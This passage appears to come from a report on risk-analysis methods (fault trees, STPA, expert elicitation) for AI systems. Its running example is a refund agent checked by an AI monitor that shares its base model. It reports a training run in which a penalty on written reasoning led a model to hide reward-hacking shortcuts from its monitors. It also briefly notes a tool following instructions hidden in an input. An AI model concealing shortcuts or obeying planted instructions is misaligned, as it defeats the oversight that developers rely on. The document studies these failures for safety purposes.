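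A fault tree that shows the common cause still gives the wrong probability if the calculation ignores it. An analyst who works up the tree gate by gate, treating the inputs to each gate as independent, gets about 0.00043, almost the original figure. Ruijters and Stoelinga show the same mistake with an AND gate whose two inputs are really one event with a probability of 0.1. The right answer is 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01.

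The new design also gives the reviewer far more work. If overload raises the reviewer's miss rate to 0.60, the result is

0.02 × 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.00552,

about 14 times the first figure.

| Assumptions about the new design | Probability of a false payment | False payments per 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0004 | 40 |
| Shared weakness | 0.00184 | 184 |
| Shared weakness and overloaded reviewer | 0.00552 | 552 |

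The shared weakness also affects the current design, which would let through 1,136 false payments if the reviewer is not overloaded. The new design would therefore roughly halve the losses instead of cutting them by a factor of 14. The company may still want the new design, but would have more reason to buy a monitor built on another model or hire a second reviewer.

The last figure assumes that the reviewer is always overloaded. If the reviewer were overloaded for only a quarter of claims, and false claims were no more common at busy times, the average miss rate would be 0.30 and the result would be 0.00276. If forgers wait for December, the average understates the risk.

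### What the risk graph contributes

The fault tree on its own would not have prompted either correction. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that analysts can't find common causes automatically from a tree, because they depend on facts outside it. Experts usually look through the cut sets for parts that one cause could affect, which the survey calls "quite informal". A risk graph can make some of that search routine, because it holds facts of the right kind:

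| Correction | Facts that could prompt it | What someone must still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | The agent and the monitor run on the same base model, and the monitor checks the agent | The share of errors that come from the weakness, and how many of them the monitor misses |
| Overloaded reviewer | The human review has the risk "careless review", and a long queue is a source of that risk | How much the new design lengthens the queue, and how many errors a hurried reviewer misses |
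| OR gate instead of AND gate | The monitor *is followed by* the review | Which claims reach the reviewer |

The company could query the graph for anything that two events in the same minimal cut set have in common. For {A, M, R}, a sufficiently complete graph would return the base model and the case file, which both the monitor and the reviewer read. The calculation leaves out the case file, so even 0.00552 may be too low.

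The gate in the last row is the hardest to get from the graph. AIRO's relation gives the order of the two controls, which is the same in both designs, so to choose the gate, someone has to know that claims without an alarm currently skip the review.

### Event trees and bow-tie diagrams

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting from one event and branching each time a safeguard works or fails. For the current design with the shared weakness, suppose the agent wrongly accepts 2,000 of 100,000 claims. The monitor misses 920 of these, and the company pays them. It flags the other 1,080, of which the reviewer wrongly approves 216 and stops 864. The 920 missed claims and the 216 wrongly approved ones make up the 1,136 false payments above.

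In an event tree, each branch's probability depends on the branches before it, so there is an obvious place for the 0.46, although an analyst can still enter 0.10 there by mistake. Touzet and colleagues explain that engineers often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for the failure of each safeguard.

A bow-tie diagram combines a fault tree and an event tree. The critical event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls sit between the causes and the event, and protective controls sit between the event and its consequences. In a bow-tie for the refund company, the critical event would be "the agent accepts a false claim". A rule that customers must send the original receipt would go on the left, and the monitor and the reviewer would go on the right.

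The bow-tie diagram is easy to discuss with people who have never seen a fault tree, but it can hide a common cause. The base model's blind spot appears on the left as a reason for the agent's error. It also weakens the monitor on the right, but the ordinary layout doesn't connect the two.

### Adapting the methods to AI

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk management organisation SaferAI, treat a pathway as an ordered chain from a hazard to a harm, including the points where safeguards may fail. They suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which combinations to estimate first.

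The paper's example of a fault tree for AI shows how easily the logic becomes ambiguous. The top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It occurs if AI generates convincing fake media AND human oversight fails to detect them OR AI targets persuadable voters OR the platform's algorithms amplify the content. Without brackets, this could mean that targeting alone is enough, although there would then be no fake media to target anyone with, or that fake media are always necessary, together with any one of the other three events. Only the first reading gives cut sets with a single event. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but a company that drew its own tree this way would not know which safeguards it could rely on.

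The review recommends Bayesian networks, *copulas* and *Markov chains* for modelling dependence. A copula describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how likely each value is on its own. In a Markov chain, the probability of each step depends on the outcome of the previous one. The review also warns against treating repeated attacks as independent, because an attacker learns from the first hundred failures before making the next attempt. In the refund system, a forger who discovers which altered receipts get through will send more of them, and the 40% will rise.

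Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) go further in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, providing a procedure and a spreadsheet to carry it out. They doubt that traditional fault trees are enough for AI, because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates the way they divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways that no diagram contains. This objection applies less to the refund tree, which treats each model as a single part and describes the arrangement around it. Still, any update to the base model could change the tree's failure rates.

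The framework divides a pathway into six elements. In one example, the AI system can add outside documents to its own knowledge base (the source). An attacker could plant a misleading document (the first hazard), which the system stores (an intermediate step). The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question (the way the risk spreads) and sends sensitive data to an outsider (the final hazard), which harms people's privacy (the area of impact). Assessors can trace pathways forwards with tools such as event trees, or backwards with tools such as fault trees.

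Within a pathway, the framework handles dependence by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused).

Assessors choose broad likelihood bands instead of exact numbers. This avoids false precision, but a correction such as the one from 0.00184 to 0.00552 may not change a scenario's band.

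Interactions between hazards get less attention. In an optional step, assessors go through a matrix of pairs, such as a capability and a kind of access, and write a new scenario for each pair whose members are more dangerous together than separately. For combinations of three or more, they rely on known or imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to check. Wisakanto and colleagues call correlated failures across several AI systems a crucial subject for future research. The refund company's agent and monitor are a small example of this problem.

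The framework's overall result is the highest risk level of any scenario. This keeps a severe risk from disappearing in an average, but it also gives ten moderate scenarios the same overall result as one. In the earlier example of ten independent cut sets, each has a probability of 0.1, but together they make failure more likely than not. The spreadsheet does list every scenario by severity and likelihood, so a careful reader can count them. In 2025 it was an early version in initial user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues left studies of its coverage and consistency for later.

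### Bow-ties drawn by developers

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers who build AI agents on different product teams at IBM, for about an hour each, and asked them to draw bow-tie diagrams. Each developer chose a risk that their team had tried to reduce, placed it in the middle of the diagram, and added causes, consequences and controls.

The controls mostly made the agents less free to act. Fifteen developers restricted their agents to predefined actions or output formats, and seven required a person to confirm or revise the agent's actions. Fourteen checked the agent's work, for example with a second model that judged its output or its use of tools. Eleven filtered the agents' inputs or outputs.

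Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. Many of these controls themselves ran on language models. One developer said of them, "you are introducing another point of failure because you're introducing another stochastic approach".

That worry is similar to the refund company's common cause, but the two problems are different. A monitor that misses a random tenth of the agent's errors is inconsistent but still catches 90% of them, while a monitor that shares the agent's blind spot may be perfectly consistent and miss the same receipts every time. The interviews show that developers often use one AI model to check another, but they do not measure how often the two models fail together.

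Seven developers raised concerns about compounding errors, which build up as one model or tool passes its output to the next. Lee and colleagues classified the developers' concerns using IBM's AI Risk Atlas and found that it did not fully cover this one. A company that filled its risk graph only from the Atlas could therefore miss a form of cascade that developers already know about.

Fifteen developers also said they had limited control over risks in components that other teams had built or that they saw as someone else's responsibility. This is a problem for any bow-tie that one person draws, because a common cause may lie in a component that person knows little about. The study did not test the diagrams, since each developer started from a known risk. All of the developers worked at one company and already had experience with such risks, so others may have fewer controls or notice less.

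### Generating fault trees from models and graphs

Experts need a lot of time to build fault trees by hand, and *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (Verkuil et al., 2022) describes the practice as subjective and error-prone. Verkuil et al. instead learn the trees from data, using domestic heaters as a case study. The refund company would struggle to do the same, because its logs don't show which of the payments that raised no alarm were false.

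Other methods start from a description of the system. The French electricity company EDF has software that converts diagrams resembling plans of pipes and instruments into fault trees, according to *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024). *Automatic Generation of Security Argument Graphs* (2014) lists methods that start from models in UML, SysML or AADL, standard languages for describing software and systems. *A Formal Transformation Method for Automated Fault Tree Generation* (2018) uses a UML activity diagram. *ArChes* (2021) generates fault trees from the charts that specify control software, and notes that earlier methods often require a lot of manual modelling and preparation.

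As Ruijters and Stoelinga explain, a complete AADL model describes how the system normally behaves, how errors behave, and how those errors change the normal behaviour. People have to supply all three descriptions, which is much of the work. The software can then combine many local rules into one large tree. This saves effort and avoids mistakes, but a common cause that nobody modelled will be missing from the tree.

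*Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) comes closer to a risk ontology. It uses a language model to extract entries from worksheets in which engineers have recorded how things can fail, why, and with what effects, and builds a knowledge graph from them. The ontology links each failure to its causes, its effects and the function it disrupts. These links are meant for identifying the causes of faults, but they could also supply many of the events in a fault tree. An analyst would still have to establish whether either of two causes alone is enough to produce a failure or both must occur together.

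The refund company could write a script that drafts a fault tree from its own graph. The script would need to know which claims reach each control, what counts as a failure of each part, and which conditions make that failure more likely. It couldn't rely only on the natural rule that an error gets through if a component makes it and every control on that component misses it. For the current design, that rule would put the agent, the monitor and the reviewer under one AND gate and give 0.0004 instead of 0.0056. Once people have recorded the facts the script needs, the company can regenerate the tree after every change to the system, which is probably the best reason to automate the drafting.

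### Where fault trees fall short

In a standard fault tree, an event either happens or doesn't. The refund reviewer gradually becomes careless, so the company has to divide a scale into steps such as "rushed" and "not rushed". Ruijters and Stoelinga describe how to convert fault trees into Bayesian networks, in which a part can have more than two states.

Fault trees also can't contain loops. The company can work around this by giving each week its own copy of the threshold, as in an unrolled Bayesian network. A standard tree also assumes that if a set of failures is enough to cause the top event, adding another failure can't prevent it. In the refund system, an additional fault can help, because a threshold that is too high also shortens the reviewer's queue. Some extended trees have a NOT gate for such cases, although analysts often take the need for one as a sign of a modelling error.

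Ordinary, or *static*, fault trees also handle timing poorly, because an AND gate requires two events but doesn't specify their order. If the company raises the threshold on Monday and a forged receipt arrives on Tuesday, the monitor may not raise an alarm, though it would have if the receipt had arrived first. NASA describes a PRIORITY AND gate for events that must occur in a particular sequence.

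*Dynamic* fault trees can also represent spare parts that take over after a failure, or one failure that disables several other parts. NASA's handbook uses this second kind of dependency to account for feedback. Analysts can convert a dynamic tree into a Markov model to calculate how the risk changes over time. This suits a server that fails and switches to a backup better than it suits the refund threshold, because the threshold drifts by small amounts and someone would have to estimate how fast.

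Finally, a failure may involve no broken part, and fault trees can include some of these cases. NASA's handbook uses the term *command faults* for cases where a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, often because it received a wrong signal. A monitor that correctly applies a threshold the company has set too high fits this description. But to put it in the tree, the analyst must already suspect the threshold and ask who sets it and on what information, and STPA starts with those questions.

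## Finding unsafe interactions with STPA

An analyst using STPA examines who directs whom, and on what information, instead of looking for broken parts, so the method can expose a threshold that is set too high. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces STPA to an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In that model, safety depends on how people, technology and their surroundings interact.

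In STPA, a *controller* is any person, team or program that can give commands, and a *control action* is one of those commands. A control action need not protect anyone. For example, accepting a claim is a control action, although people would not normally list it among the refund company's controls.

### Losses and hazardous states

The analyst first lists the *losses*, outcomes that would cost people something they value, and then the hazardous states that could lead to them. The refund company has at least two hazardous states:

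- *Unowed payments*: the system pays refunds that customers are not owed, and the company loses money.
- *Withheld refunds*: the system delays or refuses refunds that customers are owed, and honest customers lose time or money.

Both need to be on the list because a remedy for one can cause the other. A very low threshold would send nearly every claim to the reviewer, which might prevent most payments that aren't owed but would keep honest customers waiting.

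The analyst also draws a boundary around the system. Rismani and colleagues advise including the parts its designers have some control over. Here that means the agent, the monitor, the threshold and the reviewer's workload, but not the customers.

### The control structure

Next the analyst draws a *control structure*, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. For a system this small, a table can hold the same information:

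| Controller | Commands | Information it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Raise the threshold; lower it | The reviewer's past decisions |
| Monitor | Send a decision to the reviewer | The agent's decision and note; the threshold |
| Reviewer | Approve a decision; overturn it | The case file and the suspicion score |
| Agent | Accept a claim; refuse it | The claim and the receipt |

To fill in the last column, someone has to ask the manager how the weekly adjustment works. The answer identifies which data drive the change, a fact that AIRO had no place for. The column also shows that the manager receives no report on false claims that passed without an alarm or on how long the reviewer spent on each case.

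Each controller has a *process model*, its picture of the situation it is trying to control. For a person, this is a set of beliefs. For example, the manager believes that if the reviewer approved a flagged decision, the alarm was false.

The order of the controllers can depend on workplace rules. Rismani and colleagues drew a hospital alarm system in two ways. Physicians who are allowed to ignore the alarm are above it in the diagram, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system in effect controls them. The refund reviewer would be in a similar position if the company expected reviewers to follow the suspicion score.

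### Unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazardous state in a particular context and under worst-case surroundings. It can take four forms, and the analyst checks every command for each of them. For the command "raise the threshold", the results might be:

| Form | Example | Hazardous state |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The manager leaves the threshold alone while false alarms hold up honest claims | Withheld refunds |
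| Given | The manager raises it after a week in which the reviewer approved alarms without checking them | Unowed payments |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager raises it before anyone has rechecked last week's approvals | Unowed payments |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The manager keeps it high after forgers have learned which receipts get through | Unowed payments |

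The last form applies only to commands that continue over time, and a threshold stays in force until someone changes it.

A full entry names the controller, the form, the command, the context and the hazardous state. The context makes the command unsafe. Raising the threshold would have been sensible in a week when the reviewer had checked every alarm. The manager may follow the company's procedure exactly and still issue an unsafe command.

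### Loss scenarios and the feedback loop

In the final step, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a hazardous state could arise in some other way. Common causes include a poor decision rule, a wrong process model, and missing or misleading feedback.

The manager would raise the threshold after a week of careless reviews because the manager takes approvals as proof of false alarms, and the record of approvals does not show whether the reviewer looked at the receipts. The reviewer was careless because the queue was too long, and the queue was long because the monitor had raised many false alarms. Tracing the feedback loop backwards from the raised threshold thus leads to the false alarms that can start it.

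A list of hazards could include "false alarms", "careless review" and "threshold too high" without showing that each leads to the next.

A manager who looks only at the percentage of alarms overturned can't tell a hurried reviewer from a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises 500 alarms in a week, 50 of them about false claims, and the reviewer never overturns an honest claim. A careful reviewer who misses 20% of the false claims overturns 40 decisions, or 8% of the alarms. A hurried reviewer who misses 60% overturns 20, or 4%. But the careful reviewer would also overturn 4% if the monitor had raised 1,000 alarms with the same 50 false claims among them. A higher threshold may be right in that case, but it makes matters worse when the reviewer is hurried.

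The analyst turns such scenarios into requirements. For example, the company could forbid raising the threshold until a second person has rechecked a random sample of approvals. It could also add known forgeries to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

Finding the loop was easier here than it would be in practice, because the description of the refund system already mentioned the weekly adjustment. In a real company, the analyst would depend on the manager to explain the adjustment, and the manager may not think of it as part of the AI system.

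### A penalty that hid the problem

The refund loop is fictional, but a training run at Google shows how applying a control can do harm. A model trained by rewarding good results may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to spot these shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

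Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

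In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It does not show that the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts, because the comparison covers only what the model wrote.

Suppose an analyst had recorded the penalty in a risk graph with AIRO's relation for a control that *mitigates* a risk. The link would be wrong, but counting the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, the obvious check, would seem to confirm it by showing a large improvement. The link also omits the other control, which is reading the reasoning. The penalty made that control less reliable, so the graph needs a relation such as *weakens* from one control to another.

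The training process penalises mentions of shortcuts, while developers rely on those mentions to find the shortcuts. In STPA, the penalty is an unsafe control action of the "given" form. If an analyst had drawn the model's reasoning as feedback to the developers, they would have had a reason to ask what else acts on it. The refund company has the same weakness because it judges its monitor by a record that a tired reviewer distorts.

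### STPA for AI systems

Rismani and colleagues call their adaptation of STPA the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They developed it by analysing three systems:

- a Dutch hospital's model for predicting late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies;
- a Canadian research project on an artificial pancreas that learns how much insulin to give each patient;
- text-to-image models that artists use to draft storyboards for videos.

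For the hospital model, the lead researcher met a developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin project involved monthly meetings with two machine learning researchers over eight months. The text-to-image case involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including developers and artists. The lead researcher did the analyses, and the co-authors and outside experts commented on them.

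The four steps needed little change, but the researchers had to interpret them more broadly. Traditional losses such as death and property damage do not cover everything people value about these systems, so the researchers added others, such as loss of privacy, creativity and diversity. They also found that a command's safety often depended more on its social setting than on its exact timing.

Several of their scenarios resemble parts of the refund loop. In the hospital case, frequent false alarms could lead physicians to ignore or disable the alerts and miss the real ones. In the text-to-image case, the team responsible for safety requirements has too many requests to review, and the product team goes ahead with outdated filters. These are predictions, not observed accidents. For example, the hospital was running its model only in the background, and physicians were not using its output.

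The hospital case also shows that testing one component can miss unsafe interactions. The model might pass an accuracy test, but a physician who misunderstands its alarms could still choose the wrong treatment. A gap in the training data can also combine with a physician's misunderstanding, and the analyst can record both in the control structure.

Rismani and colleagues found one kind of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which a model's abilities change after an update or retraining and the safeguards no longer fit. An update to the refund company's base model could shift all the suspicion scores, so the unchanged threshold would flag different claims.

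Drawing the system's boundary was difficult. Developers could choose the training data and filters but had little insight into what a model had learned, so a boundary around the model alone was not very useful. "Use of the text-to-image platform" was too vague, because people can use it for almost anything. The researchers narrowed it to an artist making a video for a client, where they could identify who writes the prompts and who decides to publish.

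The three cases show that people can apply STPA to quite different AI systems. They are weaker evidence of how completely it finds hazards. The researchers checked their results against the literature and with experts, but nobody knew in advance which hazards a full analysis should contain. None of the three involved an AI agent like the refund company's.

### Cost and help from language models

In the text-to-image case, the lead researcher gathered the information and then spent 10 to 12 hours analyzing each of three parts of the system. The analyses yielded 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions.

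Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each of these unsafe control actions has four types of loss scenario to consider. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The refund system has seven commands, so it could have 28 unsafe control actions and 112 scenarios. This growth is proportional, with each new command adding up to 16 scenarios, although the paper describes it as potentially exponential. Checking every pair of hazards in a catalogue becomes unmanageable much sooner.

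Because much of this work is repetitive, researchers have tried giving it to language models. In an early attempt, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking in cars and a system for managing electricity demand, then compared the results with analyses that human experts had published.

With a single request, ChatGPT suggested some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When experts guided it step by step, it found everything in the published analyses and more. It did best when the experts also examined each answer before asking the next question, although this took the most time and skill. The extra findings may be partly due to the experts' work, since there was no comparison team that spent the same time without ChatGPT. The comparison also left out loss scenarios,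 the step in which the refund loop appears.

In Qi and colleagues' study, listing the parts of an unsafe control action in the prompt raised the proportion of correct answers by about six percentage points over a more general prompt. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now dated, to generate 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft braking system. People supplied the losses, hazardous states and control structure. Annotators judged 78% of the unsafe control actions and 98% of the scenarios to be both correct and useful.

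The figure for scenarios is too high. The input also included hazardous states from unrelated examples, such as a satellite that can't collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios, including a satellite communication error, were about these states. The researchers had defined scenarios that don't concern the system as incorrect, but the annotators rated all 22 correct and useful. Counting them as incorrect leaves 27 of the 50 correct and useful, or 54%. The example also came from the public STPA handbook, which may have been in the model's training data.

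*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model propose the losses, hazardous states and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for each combination of command and unsafe form, and the model has to fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a form without explanation, but not from leaving a command or feedback link out of the control structure, because the software creates entries only for what the structure contains.

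The number of unsafe control actions listed depended heavily on the model. On three systems without AI, including an infusion pump, the average per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list is not necessarily better, but an engineer who used only one model would not know what another might have added. One model's answers broke off in eight entries, which the software recorded as not applicable. The software kept a trace of the problem, but someone who read only the final table could mistake a missing answer for a safe command.

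Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to their own tool. Its controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. They found ways the tool could mislead its users, such as emailing a report with unresolved errors, mixing up results from different model versions or following instructions hidden in a system description. They used such findings to write 21 principles for the analyses the tool produces and eight for the system around it.

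The researchers tested whether a model could find these principles by analysing the tool, searching the model's output for matching keywords. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together matched 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched only 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The prompt already contained the principles, so the models may have repeated some of them from it. However, the GPT models matched six of the eight when the prompt contained no principles, so they could find most of those problems without being told. An earlier test had suggested that only the full set of principles led to complete coverage, but the researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

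Adding the 21 principles to the prompt raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

For the refund company, a language model is probably most useful for drafting the 28 unsafe control actions after people have drawn the control structure. If it misses one, the error is small and a second model may catch it. But if the control structure omits the link from the reviewer's decisions to the threshold, every later step will leave out the loop.

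### Storing the results in an ontology

The results of STPA already form a graph. Scenarios explain unsafe control actions, which lead to hazardous states, which lead to losses. Raeisdanaei and colleagues store each of these as an object in the programming language Python, with explicit links to the others. The same structure would fit an ontology with few changes. For the refund company, part of the graph could be:

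- "Approvals mistaken for false alarms" *explains* "threshold raised after careless reviews".
- "Threshold raised after careless reviews" *leads to* "unowed payments".
- "Approvals mistaken for false alarms" *relies on* "the reviewer's decisions set the threshold".
- "Recheck a sample of approvals" *addresses* "approvals mistaken for false alarms".

One benefit is traceability. If a new manager wonders why a second person has to recheck approvals, a query can follow the links from that requirement to the money it protects. A validator can also report any unsafe control action that has no requirement. Raeisdanaei and colleagues let engineers attach such records to the software, so a programmer who changes a component can see its safety responsibilities.

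Stored links also help when something changes. If the manager starts basing the threshold on customer complaints, a query can return every scenario and requirement that relied on the reviewer's decisions. Someone can re-examine those instead of repeating the whole analysis.

The third benefit is reuse. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that most published STPA results are in PDFs, which software can't easily search. With a shared format, a company that adds human review to another product could start from the refund scenarios. But reuse requires more care, because a scenario depends on its context and a copied list could discourage people from looking for new problems.

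Language models can suggest missing links. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 75 pairs of hazardous states and losses from the STPA handbook. It found all the links in the handbook and proposed others, at least one of which seems to have been omitted by mistake.

None of this finds the feedback loop unless someone has recorded where the manager gets information. Once that is recorded, a query can search for paths that lead from the threshold back to itself. It would also return healthy loops, since every control system that uses feedback contains one, so a person still has to recognise that this loop can reinforce its own errors.

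STPA may miss that two failures share a cause, because a control structure shows which components direct others but not which of them run on the same base model. An analyst could write one scenario in which the agent fails to recognise an altered receipt and another in which the monitor fails to recognise it, without noticing that both failures have the same cause. If the scenarios are stored in the same graph as the facts about which model each component runs on, a query can connect them.

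### Boundaries, length and missing probabilities

STPA depends on the analyst's judgement. If the refund company's analyst draws the system boundary around only the AI components, the weekly adjustment falls outside it and the loop is left out of the analysis. Rismani and colleagues respond that analysts can use several boundaries and connect them through shared commands and feedback. That works only if someone compares the diagrams and at least one includes the manager.

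They also suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their results, which seems the better protection. Risk graphs and fault trees also depend on judgement, but in STPA analysts choose the boundary so early that a mistake there affects everything after it.

The vocabulary of commands and feedback also does not easily describe colleagues who influence each other or make decisions together. In the refund system, the agent's note influences the monitor but is not a command, so the analyst does not check it for the four unsafe forms. The analyst can still find the cascade that starts with "receipt verified" among the loss scenarios, but only by asking whether the monitor's information could be wrong.

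A more practical objection is that few managers will read 112 scenarios, and important ones can get lost among trivial ones. Grouping helps, because one requirement often addresses several scenarios. In the hospital case, Rismani and colleagues reduced nine unsafe control actions in data collection to four broad scenarios. But grouping does not show which scenario the company should deal with first.

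STPA produces a list of possible scenarios but no probabilities. This is partly deliberate. Analysts assume worst-case surroundings so that they do not dismiss a scenario merely because it has never happened. A badly designed feedback loop also has no failure rate to look up. The lack of probabilities is still a serious limitation for a company that can afford only one new safeguard. To choose between hiring a second reviewer, replacing the monitor's base model and rechecking approvals, the company needs some idea of how likely each scenario is.

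The company could keep the full list and estimate probabilities only where they would change its decision. It could plant forgeries to measure how many false claims a hurried reviewer misses. But a long queue, a new type of forgery and a raised threshold may never have occurred together, so the company would have to ask people who know the system to estimate the probability of that combination.

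## Estimating dependence with expert judgement

The refund company's staff may know a lot about a combination of failures even if it has never occurred. An engineer may know which receipts the base model reads badly, and the manager may remember how forgers reacted the last time the threshold went up. They can estimate conditional probabilities, such as how often the monitor misses a false claim that the agent has accepted, and identify interactions that nobody has recorded. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining such probability estimates.

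### Asking about failures together

Suppose the company's experts accurately estimate that the agent accepts 2% of false claims and the monitor misses 10.7% of them. These estimates don't determine how often both fail on the same claim. In 100,000 false claims, that could happen anywhere from zero to 2,000 times. If the failures were independent, it would happen about 214 times. With the shared weakness from the fault tree, where the monitor misses 46% of the agent's errors, it would happen 920 times. A panel could therefore agree on both probabilities and still be wrong about the combination by a factor of about four if it assumed independence.

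A better question is "Of 100 false claims that the agent has wrongly accepted, how many would the monitor fail to flag at today's threshold?" This gives an expert who knows about the shared base model a reason to consider it. The company can then ask how many the monitor would miss if it ran on another supplier's model. The difference between the two answers is the expert's estimate of how many more of the 100 claims the new monitor would flag.

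Asking the question in reverse checks whether the expert's estimates are consistent. Of 100 false claims that the monitor misses, how many has the agent accepted? The figures above imply about nine. An expert who answers 50 has contradicted an earlier estimate and can decide which estimate to change.

For three or more failures, each question has to mention all the earlier ones. Take the alternative design, in which the reviewer checks every payment that raised no alarm, and suppose the company asks about the agent first, then the reviewer, then the monitor. The correct product is

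P(agent errs) × P(reviewer misses, given that the agent erred) × P(monitor misses, given that both did).

If the last question mentions only the reviewer's mistake, the answer falls back to 10.7%, because the reviewer doesn't share the weakness. The product is then 0.00043 instead of 0.00184.

Dependence can also make a combination less likely. A raised threshold makes a long queue less likely, but it may make a new type of forgery more likely because forgers learn what gets through. The company could ask how many of the next 52 weeks will have a high threshold, how many of those weeks will also have a new type of forgery, and how many of the weeks with both will have a queue of more than 200 cases.

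### A structured procedure

Most structured elicitations descend from the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts give private estimates, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a variant called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, in which the experts also talk to each other. For the refund company, it would work like this:

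1. The organiser writes a precise question that specifies the event, the conditions and the period.
2. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. They also write down their reasons.
3. The experts discuss the questions on which they disagree most.
4. Each expert privately revises the estimates. They don't have to reach a consensus.
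5. The organiser combines the revised estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* illustrates the first step. The institute asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and then for the same risk if AI models reached certain levels of ability. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 specialists' estimates rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI abilities, a fivefold difference that a single forecast would have hidden.

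The discussion matters most when the answers form groups. Suppose five people estimate that the monitor misses 10%, 12%, 15%, 50% and 60% of the agent's errors. The average is about 29%, which isn't close to anyone's estimate. If it turns out that only the two people with high estimates knew about the shared base model, the others have a good reason to revise their estimates, and the company has found a fact that belongs in its graph.

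When combining the answers, the organiser should multiply each expert's own estimates before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert thinks the agent errs on 1% of false claims and the monitor misses 10% of those errors, while another thinks the figures are 3% and 60%. Their estimates for both failing are 0.1% and 1.8%, which average 0.95%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives only 0.7%, because it doesn't account for the same expert being more pessimistic about both.

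The organiser can also include *calibration questions*, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. The refund company could ask how many of last month's planted forgeries the monitor missed. If an expert's 90% confidence ranges contain the right answer only half the time, the organiser can show the expert these results before the real questions, or give the expert's estimates less weight. Weighting requires enough calibration questions to distinguish skill from luck. The questions should also resemble the real ones, because someone who is good at estimating the monitor's ordinary error rate may be bad at estimating how often it fails together with the agent.

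### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has applied this kind of elicitation to attackers who use AI. A pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, linked one test of AI ability to one probability. In December 2025 the organisation published a full method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
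2. Break each scenario down into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, from past incidents, statistics and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability.
5. Ask experts how each quantity changes as AI becomes more capable.
6. Combine the estimates in a Bayesian network.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model calculates the expected annual damage as

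attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per successful attack.

The indicators are two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark for the human experts. For each task, they asked the experts to estimate a quantity, assuming the attackers' AI could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The team can then use the answers to convert a new AI model's benchmark score into a risk estimate without asking the experts again.

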